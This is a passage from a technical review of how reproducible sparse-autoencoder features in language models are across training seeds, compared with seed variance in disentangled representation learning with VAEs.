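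| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |

The dictionaries with little training still partly matched the reference. For BatchTopK on Gemma at 5 million activations, 67% of latents had the same partner whether matched by encoder or decoder, and the mean decoder cosine was 0.45. Most latents therefore had a recognizable counterpart, but it pointed in a rather different direction. A researcher who stops training once reconstruction levels off may have an SAE that reconstructs well but whose individual features would change with further training.

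Every comparison is between a smaller and a larger training budget, so these percentages do not measure agreement between seeds. It is also unclear whether the amount of data caused the differences. Ghosh and colleagues write that they held the number of optimization steps fixed, but also that they used each selected activation only once. At their batch size of 2,048, 5 million activations fill about 2,400 batches, compared with 244,000 for the reference. If the smaller budgets did mean fewer steps, the table reflects the effects of both stopping early and having little data.

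They also prove that, as the data grow, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data converges to the same features as one trained on all of it. The proof assumes that every optimal SAE has the same features and that training finds an optimum. Retraining experiments call both assumptions into question, so the theorem gives no independent reason to expect retrained SAEs to find the same features.

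### Layers and activation frequency

Early layers were usually the least reproducible, but the pattern across depth varied between models. In GPT-2, the unstable share at 16,384 latents fell from 22% in layer 4 to 8% in layer 7 and 3% in layer 10. Gemma's unstable share also fell with depth, although its stable share was lowest in the middle layer. In Pythia, Paulo and Belrose found nearly constant agreement across the middle layers and less in the early layers and the last one. Gerasimov and colleagues' figures for Pythia are compatible with this, since the stable share was highest in layer 7.

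The synthetic experiments suggested that common features should recur more reliably than rare ones, and this is largely true of language models. Song and colleagues grouped the matched pairs of two TopK SAEs for Pythia by how often their latents were active:

| Activations per million tokens | Pairs | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
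| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Rarity explains only part of the disagreement, though. The rarest group contains less than 1% of the pairs, so it hardly affects the overall score. About 60% of the shortfall from a perfect score comes from the large middle group, whose latents are active on 54 to 1,200 tokens per million. On GPT-2, the difference in frequency between stable and unstable features is clear but modest. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features were active on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%.

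Paulo and Belrose found that the latents active most often had counterparts in all eight other SAEs and those active least often had none, but many unmatched latents were active more often than the typical latent with eight counterparts. Song and colleagues' method would tend to hide such cases, because they define a pair's frequency as the lower of its two latents' frequencies. If a common latent has no good counterpart and is paired with a rare one, the pair goes into a low-frequency group. Part of the trend in Song and colleagues' table may come from this definition.

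### Shared starting points and different training text

The main experiments held more constant than a researcher replicating the work would. Paulo and Belrose gave every SAE the same tokens in the same order, and Gerasimov and colleagues also fixed the random sampling of activations. This isolates the effect of the initial weights, but SAEs trained on the same batches in the same order also share much of their gradient noise, which probably makes them more alike. Neither experiment varied the order separately, so the size of this effect is unknown.

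Using the same initial weights is a more serious problem. If latent 17 starts from the same direction in two SAEs, the two versions may end up close together because neither moved far. The team behind Gemma Scope, a widely used collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind, told Paulo and Belrose in a personal communication that it initialized every SAE with the same seed. Paulo and Belrose argue that earlier success in matching Gemma Scope features between neighbouring layers probably depended on this choice, but they did not measure how much the shared seed raises agreement. Anyone who uses a public collection to test whether features recur should first check that its SAEs had different seeds.

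Ghosh and colleagues' SAEs may also have shared their starting weights. Of the three matched pairs they print, two have the same position in both dictionaries (latents 2782 and 1507). If the initial weights were independent, the chance of this for any one pair would be at most about 1 in 16,000, because each dictionary has at least 16,384 latents. This is only an inference from a few examples, but if it is right, SAEs trained from different seeds would agree even less than the percentages in their table suggest.

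Changing the training text as well as the seed should reduce agreement further. Informal tests on GPT-2 suggest that the text can matter more than the seed, especially when one dataset is narrow, such as a collection of simple children's stories. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work in which training on text generated by the language model made SAEs more consistent across seeds, which also suggests that the choice of text matters. Song and colleagues did not vary the training data and list this as a limitation.

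Disagreement between SAEs trained on different text is weaker evidence against identifiability than disagreement between seeds, because identifiability concerns repeated training on the same distribution. An SAE trained on children's stories is unlikely to learn a latent for legal citations, even if the language model has a feature for them. Disagreement of this kind is a bigger problem for attempts to list all of a model's features, since each list would depend on the text used to train the SAE.

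### Whether ReLU or TopK SAEs agree more

Paulo and Belrose compared SAE designs on GPT-2 and found that ReLU and Gated SAEs, both trained with an L1 penalty, shared more features across seeds than TopK SAEs did. They also point to earlier experiments on GPT-2 in which smaller ReLU SAEs shared more than 90% of their latents. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same ranking, also on GPT-2:

| Design | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
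|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

Song and colleagues found the reverse on both of their models. TopK had the highest PW-MCC and ReLU the lowest, with a gap of 0.35 on Pythia and 0.22 on Gemma.

The choice of score can affect such a ranking. In Ghosh and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B at 50 million activations, ReLU had more shared features than BatchTopK at a cosine threshold of 0.7 (30% against 18%), but fewer at 0.5 (41% against 49%) and 0.3 (62% against 73%). ReLU had more close matches but also more very poor ones, so mean cosine and shared fraction could rank the two designs differently.

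But the score cannot explain the whole conflict. In Gerasimov and colleagues' sparser ReLU SAEs, 81% of features had a match of at least 0.7 in at least 95% of the other runs. Even if each of those matches were exactly 0.7 and all the others were zero, the mean cosine would be about 0.54. Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs on Pythia scored 0.47, so the two groups' ReLU SAEs must have differed in consistency. ReLU also remained the most stable design at every threshold Gerasimov and colleagues tried.

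Dead latents, which are never or almost never active, are a likely cause of the lower agreement between ReLU SAEs. A latent that is never active normally receives no training signal, so it stays near its random starting direction and has no match in an SAE with a different seed. Song and colleagues report more dead latents in their ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs than in their TopK and Gated ones, and many matched ReLU pairs had a cosine near zero. If the working latents of their ReLU SAEs on Pythia agreed as well as those of TopK, at 0.82, and dead latents scored about 0.1, about half the dictionary would have to be dead to bring the mean down to 0.47.

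Gerasimov and colleagues' ReLU SAEs cannot have had many dead latents, because only 0.3% of their features (about 50 of 16,384) were unstable. Their training includes a loss term that gives inactive latents part of the remaining error to reconstruct, which helps reactivate them. The JumpReLU results also suggest that such details matter. In Song and colleagues' tests, JumpReLU SAEs scored 0.49 on Pythia, where they had many dead latents, and 0.74 on Gemma, where they matched BatchTopK.

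If dead latents explain Song and colleagues' result, the result is mostly about wasted capacity. A dead latent represents no feature, so its failure to recur is not evidence about whether the features an SAE did learn are reproducible. The result would still be a fair criticism of the ReLU SAEs as trained. The explanation is less certain for Gemma, because Song and colleagues report only overall scores for that model.

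Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs may also have had more active latents than their TopK SAEs, which would favour TopK because agreement tends to fall as more latents are active. For the ReLU SAEs, they set the strength of the penalty, which does not fix how many latents are active. Ghosh and colleagues tried the same six penalties on the same layer of Gemma, and their ReLU SAEs with 16,384 latents and the weakest penalty had about 1,300 active latents per token. Song and colleagues' sweep may therefore have included ReLU SAEs with far more active latents than their best TopK SAEs, which had 20 on Pythia and 80 on Gemma.

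Gerasimov and colleagues' table allows a fairer comparison, between a ReLU SAE and a TopK SAE with about the same number of active latents (62 and 64). The ReLU SAE was much more stable but explained less of the variance, which they describe as a trade-off between stability and reconstruction. Yet the ReLU SAE with 91 active latents was also more stable than the TopK SAE with 32, and it explained almost as much variance. So worse reconstruction does not account for all of ReLU's stability advantage on GPT-2, though no pair of SAEs in the table matches on both active latents and variance explained.

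Incomplete tuning is a weaker explanation. On Pythia, the best TopK setting was the smallest $k$ in the sweep and the best ReLU setting was the strongest penalty, so either design might have scored higher if Song and colleagues had tried sparser settings. On Gemma, however, neither best setting was at the edge of the range they tried, so sparser settings would probably not have reversed TopK's lead of 0.22. All the designs also used the same learning rate, which may have suited some better than others.

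The language model could matter too, since both experiments that favour ReLU used GPT-2. Ghosh and colleagues found more shared features with ReLU than with BatchTopK at the 0.7 threshold on all three of their models, including the two that Song and colleagues used, which seems to be evidence against this. But if Ghosh and colleagues' SAEs did share initial weights, a latent that was dead in both SAEs would stay near the same starting direction and count as a match, so dead latents would raise the ReLU score instead of lowering it.

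The ReLU advantage on GPT-2 is the better-supported result, because Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison controls for sparsity and includes almost no dead latents. It is still unclear whether the advantage holds for Pythia and Gemma. To find out, researchers would need to train both designs on those models from different seeds, with the same number of active latents and the same method for reviving dead ones, and publish the full distribution of cosines so that readers could compute both a mean and a shared fraction.

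## What the features that do not recur are

On GPT-2, about a tenth of an SAE's features appeared in almost none of the other 95 runs. A feature that does not recur could be any of three things.

- It could be noise. The latent reflects its starting weights or an accident of training and stands for nothing in the language model.
- It could be a real feature that the other run missed. A dictionary has room for only some of a model's features, and different runs may fill the last places differently.
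- It could result from a different choice of axes. Both runs represent the same region of activation space, but each divides it along its own directions, so no single latent in one run corresponds to a single latent in the other.

Each explanation for an unmatched latent can be tested. If the latent is noise, removing it should do little harm. If it is a feature that the other run missed, it should be interpretable on its own, and the other run should have no substitute for it. If the runs differ only in their axes, several latents from the other run should together be able to replace it. An SAE may well contain latents of all three kinds, so the important question is how common each kind is.

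### What unmatched latents respond to

Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe every latent of two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M. They tested whether a language model could use each description to tell passages that activate the latent from passages that don't. Half the passages activated the latent, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the descriptions scored above 0.8.

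Latents with counterparts in more of the other SAEs scored higher on average, but many latents found in only one SAE also scored well. One of these responded to definite articles and other words common in legal and formal text, and its description scored 0.91. Its assigned partner in the other SAE, at a cosine of only 0.27, responded to punctuation and short connecting words and scored 0.46. Another latent responded to abbreviated place names and institutions in legal citations (0.85), while its partner, at a cosine of 0.44, responded to punctuation marks (0.49). Paulo and Belrose chose these pairs for their contrast, so the pairs are not typical. But they concluded from the scores as a whole that a single run probably misses a number of interpretable features.

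On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the descriptions of stable and unstable features differ in kind. Unstable features mostly respond to the surface form of words, such as "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words". Stable features more often respond to how words function, such as reflexive pronouns or the phrase "no longer". The difference shows up in the words that the automatic descriptions contain:

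| Word in the description | Feature reappears in under 5% of runs | 5% to 10% | 95% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| "substring" | 38.9% | 20.9% | 11.3% |
| "starting" | 27.6% | 8.2% | 5.2% |
| "phrase" | 4.1% | 20.5% | 32.0% |
| "construction" | 0.8% | 3.2% | 6.0% |

Even features that reappear in 5% to 10% of runs look noticeably more like the stable ones. The contrast is strong enough that GPT-5 correctly classified 88 of 100 new descriptions after seeing 100 labelled examples, without being told what the labels meant.

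Some unstable features have a coherent trigger and could easily be real features that other runs missed. Others look more like noise. One description groups "Perr", "Phys", "iodin" and "Coleman" as partial words with double letters in the middle, which is not true of most of them. A latent pointing in an arbitrary direction would still respond to whichever rare words happened to lie nearest, and a language model asked to describe it would look for a pattern in them. The published examples are too few to show which kind is more common.

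Each SAE in the GPT-2 experiment had about 1,600 unstable features, each of which turned up in at most one run in 20. If the missed-feature explanation is right and every run drew these features from one fixed list, the list would need at least roughly 32,000 entries (1,600 × 20), twice the size of the dictionary. That is not absurd for surface forms, since GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and many substrings span several of them.

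### Descriptions of features in random networks

A latent can also have a good description when the network's weights are random. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. Some copies were the models before training. Others had new weights drawn with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and either kept or replaced the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the model's input).

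A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, and the descriptions were scored on how well they identified the tokens on which the latents were active. In many settings, especially for the larger models, random networks scored close to trained ones. Scores fell almost to chance in a control where a trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so a word had a different vector every time it occurred.

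The control suggests why. A random network has learned nothing, but it still receives the same vector every time a given word appears, and its layers pass on an altered form of that vector, so an SAE can learn a latent for the word. In the untrained version of Pythia-6.9B, for instance, one latent's strongest activations were all on the word "papers", which makes the latent easy to describe.

Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread across tokens. In the random networks, latents tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. In the trained networks, the spread grew in later layers, and some latents responded to many tokens and still had accurate descriptions. The average score does not reflect this difference. They therefore claim only that a high average score cannot show that SAEs learn more from trained networks, not that SAEs learn nothing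 more from them.

Recurrence does separate the two cases. On the randomly initialized GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, yet Gerasimov and colleagues found that automatic descriptions could still score highly. A researcher who looked only at the descriptions could have concluded that this SAE had worked, but comparing its features with those from a second training run would have revealed the problem.

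The collapse in the random-network control may be an extreme case of missed features, so it does not prove that the features there are noise. GPT-2's vocabulary has about three times as many tokens as these SAEs had latents. If the latents mostly represent single tokens, each run has to leave many tokens out.

The unstable features of the trained GPT-2 respond mainly to the form of particular words, as do the features SAEs find in random networks. Unstable features may therefore often represent information about the input that the model passes along, while stable ones more often represent something the model has computed. Neither group tested this, but one could check whether unstable features in a trained model have close counterparts in an SAE trained on its token embeddings.

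### What happens when they are removed

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how much stable and unstable features matter by setting the activations of randomly chosen features to zero. They recorded how much explained variance the SAE lost and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token when it ran on the resulting reconstruction. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones because unstable features are active less often.

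This adjustment was generous to the unstable group, which, based on the features' average activation frequencies, was active about 1.6 times as often in total as the stable group. Yet removing it reduced explained variance only slightly and worsened prediction only modestly. Removing far fewer stable features harmed both substantially more.

Unstable features also make up little of the SAE's total activity. There are about 1,600 of them, each active on 0.18% of tokens, so they account for about three of the 64 latents active on a typical token.

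Averages over all tokens could hide a feature that matters a great deal on the few tokens where it is active. On Pythia-70M, Lim and colleagues measured how much the reconstruction error rose when they removed a feature, counting only tokens on which it was active. This increase separated stable from unstable features well. If stable features have the larger effect, as their larger activations on GPT-2 suggest, then unstable features matter less even where they are active.

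We would expect noise to have weak effects, but rare real features would have them too. Another experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues makes it less likely that the features that do not recur are pure noise. They built an SAE from features that recurred often across runs (reappearance probabilities of about 0.3 or more) and trained it briefly. Some of its features then shifted to directions with lower reappearance probabilities. Training reduces reconstruction error, so those directions were probably useful for reconstruction.

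### Subspaces that reappear

Gerasimov and colleagues favour the explanation that unstable features often come from different choices of axes. Their evidence concerns the unstable features as a group. They put the decoder vectors of a group into a matrix, compute its singular values $\sigma_k$ (which measure how far the vectors extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions), and define the effective rank as

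$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

The effective rank of a set of vectors is $r$ if they spread evenly over exactly $r$ perpendicular directions, and lower if they favour some of those directions over others. For groups of equal size, the effective rank was 59 to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions for unstable features and 80 to 81% for stable ones.

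Unstable features also occupy much the same part of activation space across seeds, even though the individual vectors differ. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions of one run's unstable features accounted for nearly as much of another run's unstable features as that run's own main directions did. A linear classifier trained to recognize unstable decoder vectors in one SAE also did almost as well on another. Its F1 score was about 0.7, whereas calling every feature unstable would score about 0.2.

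This is good evidence that the latents don't point in completely random directions. But it doesn't establish that the runs learned different axes for the same content. If each run learned a different subset of one large set of word-fragment features, the subsets would also span similar subspaces. So would noisy latents that training had pushed towards the directions in which activations vary most.

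The features that do not recur also span a large subspace. Its effective rank of 0.59 to 0.65 corresponds to about 450 to 500 dimensions, compared with about 620 for stable features. In the synthetic experiment that demonstrated axis choice, 20 features shared a plane, which has only two dimensions.

Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that axis choice explains every unstable feature. They also note that the size and membership of the two groups depend on the chosen thresholds.

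A better test of axis choice would check whether latents from another run can jointly replace an unstable feature. Li's ablation experiments on vision encoders came close to this. All the latents of a second SAE combined could replace only a few of the features that a single matched latent had failed to replace. This is hard to explain if the second SAE had merely represented the same content along other axes. However, the result may not hold for language models.

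### Predicting stability from a single run

Lim and colleagues showed that whether a feature in one run will reappear in another is quite predictable, which it could not be if every feature had the same chance of recurring. For their TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, they fitted a logistic regression to six statistics, all of which a researcher can compute from a single run.

They report its accuracy as an AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen stable feature above a randomly chosen unstable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. With all six statistics, the AUROC was 0.869:

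| Statistic | AUROC on its own | Loss if removed from the six |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour crowding | 0.816 | 0.032 |
| Contribution to reconstruction when active | 0.802 | 0.002 |
| Mean activation when active | 0.780 | 0.037 |
| Length of the encoder vector | 0.614 | 0.009 |
| Activation frequency | 0.610 | 0.000 |
| Encoder offset | 0.545 | 0.004 |

Neighbour crowding is the mean cosine between a feature's decoder vector and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Frequency is a much weaker predictor and adds nothing once the other five predictors are known, although earlier work had treated it as the main sign of a reproducible feature.

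The task was somewhat easier than predicting whether each feature would recur, because Lim and colleagues left out features that matched in only one of the two other seeds and features active fewer than 100 times in 1.3 million tokens. Still, the classifier transferred well to larger models. Without any new labels, it scored 0.846 on Pythia-160M and 0.819 on Pythia-410M, close to the 0.852 and 0.831 of classifiers fitted to those models. On GPT-2 it scored 0.772, against 0.823 for a classifier fitted there, but only after the statistics were rescaled to GPT-2's range. It transferred poorly from early to late training. A classifier fitted after 50 million tokens scored 0.697 on the same SAEs after 1 billion.

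Features in crowded regions recur more often than isolated ones. Lim and colleagues had expected the reverse, because they thought every run would have to find an isolated direction, while a crowded region would leave room to rotate the axes.

Crowded features in language models tend to be more stable, which is a problem for a simple axis-choice explanation. In the synthetic experiment with 20 features in a plane, those 20 were the unstable ones, and they were also the most crowded. Their directions were about 18 degrees apart, so the mean cosine between one of them and its ten nearest neighbours was about 0.5. The other features pointed in generic directions and were much less crowded. If most instability in language models arose in the same way, crowding would predict instability there too.

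Lim and colleagues discuss two explanations for why features in crowded regions recur more often than isolated ones. The first is that crowded regions represent important concepts, which many latents cover in every run, while isolated features may be artifacts of initialization. The second, which would leave axis choice tenable, is that the high recurrence of crowded features is an illusion. If a region is crowded in every run, some latent will probably lie within the 0.7 threshold even if it represents a different feature.

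The activations count against this second explanation. As described earlier, matched latents were active on the same tokens, especially in crowded regions, while the next-closest latents were not. Lim and colleagues also repeated the prediction while requiring matched latents to have an activation correlation of at least 0.5, and the AUROC stayed at 0.872. They then randomly rotated the other dictionary and labelled the features closest to it as stable. Crowding predicted those labels no better than chance, which rules out a purely geometric effect.

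Some isolated features are plausibly artifacts of initialization. Random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly all isolated, so a latent that has barely moved from its starting point will be isolated too, and it will have no match in a run that started elsewhere. Prediction was easiest early in training, perhaps because the statistics mostly picked out the latents that had already moved. After 50 million tokens, only 15% of the labelled features were stable and the AUROC was 0.937. But longer training alone cannot make every feature stable, because the unstable share on GPT-2 levelled off above zero.

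A looser version of axis choice can still fit the crowding result, because vectors can share a subspace without being close together. For example, a thousand random directions in 450 dimensions have a typical nearest-neighbour cosine of only about 0.15. Unstable features could therefore be isolated from one another and still lie in the lower-rank subspace that Gerasimov and colleagues found. But this version no longer predicts anything about crowding, so the crowding result isn't evidence for or against it.

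### Concepts that lie on curves and surfaces

Axis choice could also arise because some concepts are not single directions. Paulo and Belrose suggested that SAEs with different seeds might find different ways to "linearize" nonlinear features. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) developed this idea into a general argument.

Many concepts take a continuous range of values. Bhalla and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences such as "Today it's 60 degrees Fahrenheit outside", varying the number, and found that the activations lay along a smooth curve. Activations for days of the week formed a circle, those for years a helix and those for colours a curved surface. Such curves and surfaces are called manifolds. The model appears to use them, because moving an activation along one changed the model's predictions smoothly, for instance through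 a series of words for temperature.

A latent can add only one direction to the reconstruction, so an SAE needs several latents to represent a manifold. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing this:

- In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the flat subspace that contains the manifold. The same latents are active at every point, and their strengths encode the position.
- In tiling, each latent covers a stretch of the manifold, and different latents become active as the value changes. One might respond to freezing temperatures and another to mild ones.

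Neither arrangement is unique, because many sets of directions span the same subspace and the boundaries between tiles can fall in different places. Bhalla and colleagues therefore argue that different seeds may produce different but equally valid decompositions of the same manifold. The uniqueness theorem of Nelson and colleagues also does not cover captured manifolds whose latents are always active together, because it requires inputs that separate those latents.

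In practice, SAEs did something between the two. Bhalla and colleagues trained five SAE designs on Llama-3.1-8B and measured how many latents it took to reconstruct each manifold. Accuracy kept improving as latents were added, well past the number of dimensions the manifold occupied, so the SAEs had spread it over many partly redundant latents, a pattern the researchers call dilution. In the manifold for calendar years, some latents responded to a particular final digit, and so were active once a decade, while others represented the decade. In synthetic tests, dilution appeared as $k$ increased. This may help explain why features usually become less stable at higher $k$, since redundancy gives each run more ways to divide up the same manifold.

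But simple manifolds would not produce much instability by the usual measure. Suppose two runs each tile a circle with evenly spaced latents. With four latents per run, the spacing is 90 degrees, so no latent in one run can be more than 45 degrees from the nearest latent in the other. The cosine of 45 degrees is 0.707, just enough to count as a match, and more latents would match more closely. Different tilings can cause many failed matches only if the manifold curves through more than a few dimensions.

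The direct evidence for shared manifolds is limited. Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs of different designs and found that their decoder directions agreed only weakly, but their codes for points on a particular manifold agreed strongly. They conclude that SAEs preserve the shapes that features collectively represent, even when the individual features differ. But as they point out, any SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry, so some of this agreement was inevitable. And because they varied the design and not just the seed, the comparison doesn't show how much of the disagreement between seeds comes from manifolds.

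The crowding result does not rule out the manifold account, because latents that represent the same manifold need not point in similar directions. Latents that span a subspace can be nearly perpendicular. In a small test with three latents for each of three manifolds, Bhalla and colleagues could not recover the groups from decoder cosines, but they could recover them from which latents were active together. Neighbour crowding uses only decoder cosines, so it could miss the places where an SAE could use different sets of axes.

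The account fits less well with what unstable features respond to. The manifolds that Bhalla and colleagues studied represent quantities and concepts such as temperature, age and colour, whereas the unstable features of GPT-2 mostly respond to fragments of words. Spelling might also have a continuous geometry, but Bhalla and colleagues' examples do not include one. A more direct test would be to retrain an SAE from many seeds and check whether the latents that represent known manifolds are less likely to reappear than other latents that are active equally often.

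## Comparison with seed variance in disentangled representation learning

Researchers in disentangled representation learning encountered the seed problem several years before SAE researchers did. They trained networks to recover the separate factors behind images, such as an object's shape, size and position, and found that success depended heavily on the seed. Nelson and colleagues describe SAE instability as a similar phenomenon. One of them, Francesco Locatello, was also the lead author of the main study of the earlier problem.

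### One latent for each factor

Most of this work used variational autoencoders (VAEs). Like an SAE, a VAE has an encoder and a decoder and learns to reconstruct its input. But its code is short, often about 10 latents, and its decoder is usually a deep nonlinear network. The encoder also adds noise. For each latent $j$ it outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$, and the decoder receives a random draw from the Gaussian distribution they define. With squared reconstruction error, the loss is

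$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - \log \sigma_j^2 - 1\right).$$

The second term is zero for a latent with $\mu_j = 0$ and $\sigma_j = 1$ on every input. Such a latent is noise that carries no information about the image, so the term penalizes each latent the VAE uses to encode the image. In a standard VAE, $\beta$ is 1. The β-VAE increases this penalty by using a larger $\beta$, which often improved disentanglement.

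A representation is disentangled if each latent tracks one of the factors that generated the data, such as an object's size. The usual test datasets contain images that a program rendered from chosen values of each factor, so researchers can compare the latents with the true factors. One common score, the mutual information gap (MIG), measures how much more information the most informative latent carries about a factor than the second most informative one, as a fraction of the information needed to specify the factor, and averages this over factors. Size contributes 1 if one latent encodes it perfectly and no other latent carries any information about it, and 0 if the two most informative latents carry equal amounts.

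### Why images alone do not determine the factors

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can recover the factors of arbitrary data from the data alone. The simplest case has two independent factors $z_1$ and $z_2$, say size and brightness, that both follow a standard Gaussian distribution. Rotate them by 45 degrees (and flip one axis) to get

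$$z'_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z'_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

These are also two independent standard Gaussian variables, because a Gaussian cloud with equal spread in all directions looks the same after any rotation. A decoder that undoes the rotation before drawing the image produces the same images with the same probabilities. But changing only the size changes both $z'_1$ and $z'_2$. A method given only images cannot determine which pair of variables produced them, so the variables it learns must be entangled with respect to at least one pair.

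The theorem is not limited to Gaussian factors. If the factors are independent and have a probability density, we can convert each one separately into a standard Gaussian variable by matching percentiles. Call this conversion $q$. Rotating the converted factors with a matrix $A$ and converting back gives

$$f(z) = q^{-1}\big(A\,q(z)\big),$$

which has the same distribution as $z$ but, for a suitable $A$, mixes every factor into every coordinate. There are infinitely many suitable rotations, so there are infinitely many equally good explanations of the data.

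Locatello and colleagues' result means that a disentanglement method needs inductive biases, assumptions that favour some solutions over others, and that the dataset has to match those assumptions. They do not conclude that disentanglement is impossible in practice.

The theorem is about structural identifiability and does not imply that different seeds will disagree, because a method could arrive at the same wrong rotation every time. Researchers had to train many models to find out how much the seed matters.

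### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues tested six VAE-based methods on seven image datasets. They trained each method at six regularization strengths with 50 seeds per setting, for a total of 12,600 models. All the models had the same network architecture and 10 latents. They used six scores, including MIG, to measure how well each model had disentangled the true factors.

The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores on average. Method and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the remaining 41% was attributed to the seed. In many cases, a run with a good seed and a bad regularization strength scored higher than a run with a bad seed and a good regularization strength.

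They conclude that seeds and hyperparameters matter more than the choice of method. Combined, the two do account for more of the variance, 63% against the method's 37%, but regularization strength alone added only 22 percentage points. Some of the variance assigned to the seed may be measurement error. Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, argue that the scores themselves introduce some of it. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study that produced these percentages, reports that the scores do not always agree on which models are disentangled.

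Large differences between seeds would matter less if researchers could recognize the good runs. Locatello and colleagues checked whether reconstruction error, the full training loss or other quantities that require no labels could predict the disentanglement scores, and found no consistent pattern. They also tried choosing the method and regularization strength on a dataset with known factors and applying them to another dataset. The chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model 59% of the time when they used the same score on both datasets, and 55% when they also changed the score. Choosing at random would give about 50%. Even with a good setting, a researcher would not know which of its 50 seeds to keep.

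### Why variational autoencoders sometimes succeed

VAE latents sometimes align with the true factors, which is surprising if every rotation of the latents fits the data equally well. Earlier work traced this alignment to the encoder adding noise to each latent independently. *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius, 2021) builds on that work.

Suppose that changing one latent alters many pixels and changing another alters only a few. The first needs precise values, so training gives it little noise, while the second can tolerate more. Rotating the two latents by 45 degrees would make their noise correlated, and an encoder with independent noise cannot produce that. The loss therefore favours certain axes. These are roughly the directions that principal component analysis would find in a small neighbourhood of the data, and in the standard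 datasets they happen to coincide with the factors that people chose.

Zietlow and colleagues tested this by altering two standard datasets. They changed each image slightly, preserving all the factors but giving the data different local principal components. The leading VAE methods then disentangled the factors far less well. A non-VAE method that exploits how factors change over time did as well as before, so the factors were still recoverable.

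The VAEs had therefore succeeded earlier because the encoder's bias happened to match the data. On data it didn't match, the same bias could lead every seed to the same wrong axes.

### Using agreement between runs to choose a model

Duan and colleagues proposed comparing runs with each other when the true factors are unknown. Their method, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), assumes that disentangled representations are similar across runs and that entangled ones differ. They expect the similarity because the preference for local principal components should lead successful runs to the same axes, up to order and sign. They expect the differences mostly because, in earlier experiments, networks trained on the same task had learned different internal representations.

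To compute UDR, they train several models with the same settings and different seeds, and measure how similarly each latent of one model and each latent of another respond to the same images. They leave out latents that are nearly pure noise. If a latent has similarities $R_1, R_2, \dots$ with the latents of the other model, it receives

$$\frac{(\max_j R_j)^2}{\sum_j R_j}.$$

A latent with one match of 0.9 and no other similarities scores 0.9, while a latent with two matches of 0.6 scores only $0.36/1.2 = 0.3$ because its information is spread over two latents. The score for a pair of models is the average over the informative latents of both. A model's final score is the median over its pairs.

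UDR compares what the latents respond to, while PW-MCC compares decoder directions, so UDR is closer to a measure of code consistency than of dictionary consistency. Unlike PW-MCC, UDR also penalizes a latent for having several partial matches.

Duan and colleagues evaluated UDR on 5,400 models, many of them from Locatello and colleagues' study. UDR's ranking of models had an average rank correlation of 0.54 with four scores that use the true factors, and a version that also compared models with different settings reached 0.60. The four scores correlated with each other only a little more strongly, at 0.67 on average. For the three types of VAE that Duan and colleagues report in detail, however, UDR's correlation with MIG ranged from 0.40 to 0.81 depending on the type and the dataset.

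A model's UDR score depends on the other models in its group. Duan and colleagues call this a herd effect and acknowledge that UDR cannot detect a single disentangled model among entangled ones. Standard UDR is therefore better at choosing a hyperparameter setting than at picking out good seeds, which is the problem Locatello and colleagues had left unsolved.

UDR also does not penalize a model for learning only some of the factors. Duan and colleagues observed that such models often score higher than models that learn all of them. Estermann, Marks and Yanik (2020), in *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time*, showed that this becomes a serious problem when researchers optimize for agreement. They trained a population of VAEs, scored them by UDR, and repeatedly replaced the settings and weights of low-scoring members with those of better ones. The winning models consistently learned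 the same few factors, those that changed the images most, and then stopped improving. One example had a UDR of 0.90 but a MIG of 0.20.

Since the models reliably learned the most visible factors, Estermann and colleagues selected images in which those factors barely varied and trained again, which forced the models to learn others. After several rounds, they used the learned latents as labels to train a final model, which disentangled two standard datasets better than earlier unsupervised methods. Agreement between models was a good sign that they had learned particular factors correctly, but not that they had learned all of them.

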